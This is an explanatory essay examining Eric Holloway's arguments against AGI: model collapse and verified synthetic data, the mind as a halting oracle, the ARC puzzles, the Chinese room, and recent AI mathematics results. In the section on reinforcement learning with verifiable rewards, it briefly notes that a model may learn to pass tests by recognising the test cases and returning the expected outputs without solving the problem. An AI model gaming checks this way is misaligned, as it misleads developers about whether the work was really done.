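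Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that an image model that had seen only 500 real handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining on synthetic data filtered by a checker, while one retrained without filtering deteriorated badly. Their analysis of a linear model shows that repeated filtering eventually pulls the model towards whatever the checker favours, so the early gains level off and may reverse unless the checker is unbiased. Models are often poor checkers of their own work. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a model revising its own text usually stops improving it within a few rounds.

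### The 2026 theorem on self-training

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives the most careful argument for a position like Holloway's. In each round, a model learns from a mixture

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is the true distribution of the data, Q is the current model's distribution and α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. If α falls to zero over time, the model loses variety and drifts away from the truth. Zenil also uses the data processing inequality to argue that a closed loop cannot gain information about P.

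The result is different if α stays above some fixed level. For an idealised model with unlimited capacity, each round multiplies the gap between Q and P by 1 − α. If α is 10%, about 12% of the gap remains after 20 rounds. Zenil therefore calls the impossibility result "conditional rather than universal".

The theorem supports Holloway on the closed loop he described. It also covers his suggestion of using every available model, since a group of models that learn only from one another eventually degenerates too. Variety among the models may delay this, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for it as a remedy.

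However, Zenil defines an outside signal broadly, including feedback from the environment, simulator results and output that an independent checker has approved. Zenil argues that the singularity requires machines to become autonomous, which would drive α to zero. But a machine that runs its own experiments could be independent of people and still receive a constant outside signal.

A falling α doesn't always cause collapse either. In the accumulation experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the original stories made up only a fifth of the data by the fifth round, and their share would approach zero with more rounds. But the error in their linear model stays within a limit because the early data remain and the dataset keeps growing. Zenil's proof instead assumes that all the artificial data come from the latest model and that every round has the same amount of random error. *When Does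 Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds that a model can avoid collapse while training only on another model's output, if that other model learns from stable sources.

### How developers use checked output

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes checking a model's output as an important way to select what is useful in practice. The simplest method is to generate many solutions, discard those that fail the check and train the model on the rest. Yi and colleagues call this a core part of modern language-model development and give DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example.

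The other common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem and one passes all the tests. The training program makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If the chance of success on such problems rises from 1/16 to 1/2, the gain is 3 bits of what Dembski and Marks call active information. The model learned from the test results which attempt to imitate.

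DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly in this way, using tests for code and known answers for mathematics. It trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, using Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean can verify a proof nobody has seen before, so developers need to supply only the statement to prove.

These methods have limits. A model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Zenil also points out that reliable checkers exist only where a formal system determines what is correct. Poetry has no such checker, so Holloway's argument is stronger when he compares language models with poets. But poets read other people's work, hear from readers and have experiences to write about, so the poet in his comparison is not in a closed loop.

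## Why Holloway thinks better models do not lead to AGI

Holloway believes that human minds can do things no program can. If that is true, no improvement will turn a language model into AGI, because a better model is still a program. He bases this belief on the halting problem, a result in computer science.

### The mind as a halting oracle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program will finish or run forever. Suppose a program, H, could. Someone could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will loop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

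A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always gives the right answer, so it cannot be a program. Jonathan Bartlett, a colleague of Holloway's, proposed modelling the human mind as one, and Holloway defended the idea in *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (Mind Matters, 2018).

The main objection is that people don't seem able to solve the halting problem either. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would know whether the conjecture is true, yet mathematicians worked on it for more than 250 years without finding out.

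Holloway replies that an oracle can be partial. If one question is removed from those a complete oracle could answer, no program can answer all the rest. An oracle that could would be weaker than the complete one but still stronger than any program. The concept is coherent, but that doesn't show that people fit it. Ordinary programs can also settle many cases. For example, a program with no loops or repeated calls always stops, and one that returns to exactly the same state without new input never does. In 2024 researchers finished classifying every Turing machine with five states, a family of very small programs, and software did most of the sorting.

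Holloway would have to show that people can settle a set of cases that no program could. No experiment can show this directly, because a person answers only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that prints it.

His evidence is therefore indirect. He imagines an inventor who wants a new app, "Facegramizon", without designing it. The inventor describes the result and has a computer run every possible program until one produces it. Many of the programs never stop. The computer can avoid getting stuck by running them in turns, but the search is then very slow. An oracle would speed it up by discarding the endless programs, so Holloway thinks observers could infer an oracle's involvement from its effect on a search. But real developers also save an enormous amount of time, without an oracle, by adapting software that already works instead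 of searching through every possible program.

The premise is not widely accepted. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book, notes that no argument for a non-computable mind has gained the general agreement that Turing's proof has. A participant in *Eric Holloway*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum, told him that it "seems far from obvious that humans are halting oracles". Even Winston Ewert, who contributed to the same book as Holloway and Marks, models human problem-solving as a sophisticated algorithm, according to Intelligent Design the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026).

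Holloway has become more confident over time. Holloway (2021) ended a dialogue on the subject by calling the idea a "possible, yet extraordinary, explanation for human ingenuity". In May 2025, Mind Matters introduced episode 343 by saying that he and Marks explain why it is "not even mathematically possible" for the mind to be a computer.

### The ARC puzzles

Holloway made his most testable claim in *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (Mind Matters, 2024). He argued that a scientific theory must be open to disproof, and that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, now made the idea of human-like AI open to disproof too. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

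Holloway reported that people could solve about 85% of the puzzles and the best program only 30%. He reasoned that each puzzle requires a new principle, that a solver can therefore be modelled as a halting oracle, and that human success "strongly suggests the human mind is non-algorithmic". He added that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

They held up for about three months, until OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% with a large computing budget in December 2024. Chollet's team then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3% and the average person 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on that version.

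The inference was weak even before o3. Holloway compared it to Bell's inequality in physics, which limits how strongly the measurements of two particles can agree if neither can affect the other at a distance. Experiments exceeded the limit, which ruled out such theories. The halting problem sets no such limit on a finite set of puzzles, because there is always a program that solves them all, such as one that prints the answers. The 30% score showed how good programs were in 2024. Now that programs solve the puzzles too, Holloway would have to conclude either that those programs are halting oracles, which is impossible by definition, or that the puzzles never required one.

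### The Chinese room

Holloway also argues that a program would understand nothing even if it performed as well as a person. He relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would find sensible, though he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

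In Mind Matters' *AI and the Chinese Room Argument* (2023), Holloway turns the man in Searle's Chinese Room into a librarian and calls language models "computerized librarians". He told the Mind Matters podcast in 2025 that it was as if a programmer had read Searle and written ChatGPT from the description.

Holloway applied Searle's argument to newer AI in Mind Matters' *Tech Hype Watch* (2024), a reply to the author Robert Wright. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and in some systems taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Wright saw this as a map of meaning and thought it made Searle's argument out of date. Holloway answered that the librarian is now simply looking up ones and zeros under more complicated rules. However sophisticated AI becomes, he wrote, it will still be a rule-based system, so Searle's argument will still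 apply.

Holloway supports this with the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that everything physical reduces to computation. The usual thesis is only that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. If his broader version were true, the brain would be a computer. He can accept that only because he thinks the mind is more than the brain, which is the point in dispute.

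The best-known objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics reply that a second, Chinese-speaking mind might then be running in the man's head without his knowing, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

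For AGI, though, the dispute matters less than Holloway suggests. Searle assumes that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. Even if his argument is sound, it does not rule out building a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work without understanding any of it.

Holloway and Searle also disagree about where minds come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle thought biological processes produce minds. In Holloway's dialogue *A Thought Experiment on the Mind, the Brain — and AI* (Mind Matters, 2024), a character notices that as AI has improved, it has become less like the brain and more like thought. Neural networks learn from constant correction and build complex concepts out of simple ones, much as pupils do at school, but the character has never heard of the brain using the same algorithm. He wonders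 how the brain could then be producing his thoughts. But different mechanisms can do the same job, just as quartz watches and pendulum clocks both keep time, even though the watches are more accurate and have no pendulum.

### Lookup tables, calculators and memorised answers

Holloway has several explanations for why language models perform so well. The first is that they look everything up. GPT-3 has far too few weights to store a table of possible texts, but his 2023 Chinese room essay more specifically likens attention, a central part of current models, to a library's index.

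For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to 100%, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "The dog chased the ball until it was tired", the mixture for "it" might be 70% "dog", 20% "ball" and 10% everything else. Although this resembles a lookup, as the words "key" and "value" suggest, the network computes the keys and values from each new text, so there is no fixed catalogue of answers and the mixture may never have occurred before.

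Holloway also stressed on the podcast that ChatGPT predicts only the next character, not "a cohesive unit of thought". The AI company Anthropic tested a similar claim in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Its researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, appeared before the model wrote that line's first word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The model produces one token at a time, but in this case it had selected the end of the line in advance. A follower of Searle could still deny that it understood the poem.

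The second explanation is outside software. Marks said on the podcast that developers had added a mathematics mode to chatbots and borrowed from the mathematics program Mathematica. He said ChatGPT had perfectly solved a problem from his graduate course that he gave it as a PDF. Holloway agreed that the neural networks were not responsible and called the practice "cheating basically". Chatbots do often use a calculator or run code. But at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* notes that they worked in natural language and within the contestants' time limits. OpenAI ran its model without tools or internet access.

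Holloway's third explanation is that the training data may already contain the answer. This is plausible for Marks's problem, which came from a textbook. It is less plausible for the Olympiad, which sets new problems every year, although they often resemble older ones. It cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before.

### Creativity and the mathematics of 2026

Holloway begins his Mind Matters essay on creativity with two criteria: a creative work must be new, and it must generate a new insight. Newness alone is not enough. A sequence of 100 coin flips has almost certainly never occurred before, because there are about 10^30 possible sequences, but nobody would call it creative. Holloway thinks that even the two criteria together are inadequate. On the podcast, he said that AI models "cannot ever possibly be creative", because they degenerate when they train on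 their own output.

The coin example is good, but it is a problem for his 2023 proof. The flips have 100 bits of entropy and no insight, so a limit on entropy is not a limit on insight. Model collapse also doesn't settle whether a particular work is creative. A poet may write good poems now even if they would stop writing well after years of solitary confinement.

Holloway was more specific about mathematics. In Mind Matters' *Will Artificial Intelligence Revolutionize Math?* (2024) he argued that:

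- machines cannot create novelty, and a good theorem requires it;
- a search for a counterexample may have to cover infinitely many cases, and may never end;
- many problems are NP-complete, which he explains as becoming exponentially harder when they get slightly bigger.

He concluded that the mathematician's job of discovering new theorems was "safe forever more".

Two years later, AI had solved several well-known open problems, including the unit distance problem. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2n pairs. Erdős found grids that do slightly better and conjectured that nothing does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this.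 The mathematician Noga Alon called the disproof a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). The model had to prove that the number of pairs in a construction keeps exceeding n raised to some fixed exponent above 1 as n grows, because a single arrangement of points could not refute a conjecture about all large values of n.

The Jacobian conjecture, by contrast, was disproved by a single counterexample. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a person working with Anthropic's model Fable found it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed than he would have been by a proof, and said it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". But the mathematician Terence Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample. The space of possible counterexamples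 is infinite, as Holloway wrote, but a good method does not have to search all of it.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published in October 2026, weakened his point about scaling. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. Solving it means finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The paper gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. If the exponent were √n, for example, 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That would still be far too many to run, but the growth is no longer exponential in n. Regardless of this result, human mathematicians face the same hard problems and still prove theorems.

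An earlier result of this kind came in 2021, when Adam Zsolt Wagner's program refuted five conjectures in graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. Holloway responded in Mind Matters' *Did an AI Disprove 5 Math Conjectures With No Human Help?* (2021) with a story about Marvin the Marvelous, a pig that seemed to solve advanced mathematical problems. Marvin's owner labelled eight bins with possible answers and filled the correct one with slop, and Marvin always chose it. Holloway implied that Wagner's program was like Marvin because a mathematician rewarded its guesses for being close to a disproof.

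But unlike Marvin's owner, Wagner did not know the answers. He gave his program a way to measure its progress. One conjecture held that the sum of two numbers calculated from a connected graph with n points is never less than √(n−1) + 1. The program could calculate that sum for any graph and favor graphs with lower sums, and it eventually found a graph with 19 points that broke the rule. Wagner gave the program more direct help with another conjecture. He told Quanta Magazine (2022) that it had failed to find a counterexample, but that its best guess made it obvious to him what to try.

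In June 2026, Holloway's author page at Mind Matters listed no essay newer than December 2024, so he does not seem to have answered the unit distance result there. Judging from his earlier arguments, he might reply that people posed these problems and wrote the mathematics from which the models learned. Castelvecchi (2026) gives this some support, reporting in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems still mostly reuse techniques from the existing literature. Scientific American similarly reports that a 2026 proof combined methods people had already tried and needed few new ideas. The proof showed that, in a large class of networks, a few well-chosen loops can cover every connection exactly twice.

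That doesn't describe every result. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that people had failed to solve for 60 years. Mathematicians had always started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, but the model took an entirely different approach. The reply also applies to people, since most mathematicians learn from other people's work and many solve problems that someone else posed.

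It isn't clear what result Holloway would now accept as evidence against him. His colleagues at Mind Matters have been more definite. *Is AI Truly Creative?* (2025) proposed that sceptics must concede that AI is creative once it solves a long-standing open problem without human guidance, and named the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The solution to Price's problem arguably meets that standard, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

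No AI result could contradict the Chinese room argument, because the argument allows for perfect performance. Holloway's 2024 claim about new theorems was testable, and it has turned out to be wrong. The same essay also contains a harder test. Drawing on the mathematician G. H. Hardy, Holloway wrote that a good theorem leads to greater discoveries. He could ask for an AI system that chooses its own question and develops a theory that mathematicians then build on.

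### What he fears from AI

Holloway does not expect a singularity, and he has treated the idea of a dangerous superintelligence mainly as a joke. In a comic essay for Mind Matters, he proposed a "Terminator test" to protect people from "humanized mass murdering robots" by telling an all-powerful AI apart from a human. He does not believe that anyone can build such an AI, but the essay draws on Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Holloway argues that benevolence is such a property, so nobody can guarantee that an AI will be benevolent.

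This goes further than the theorem. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to be easy to check. Proving that a large neural network is benevolent is hard in practice because nobody has a precise definition of benevolence and the networks are very hard to analyse.

He takes the harm people could do to themselves more seriously. On the podcast he said that relying on AI too much would "destroy human creativity" and lead to the collapse of human endeavours. He compared AI to an "anti-Newton", which digs away at the bottom of the mountain of human knowledge instead of standing on top of it. This worry follows from his belief that models rely on human work and would decline if people stopped producing it. But it doesn't depend on that belief, because students who hand all their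 writing to a chatbot get less practice whether or not the chatbot is creative.

Holloway is optimistic about jobs. According to Mind Matters' summary of his essay on "ghost work", the hidden paid labour behind services that look automatic, he argues that more automation creates a greater need for human workers. Marks was less reassuring on the podcast, where he expected AI to threaten jobs that follow a set procedure and predicted a "gut punch" for graphic designers. Holloway's argument works best for services that need people every time a customer uses them. A trained model does not, so the number of labelling jobs depends more on how many new models companies train and how much of that training they hand over to automatic checkers.
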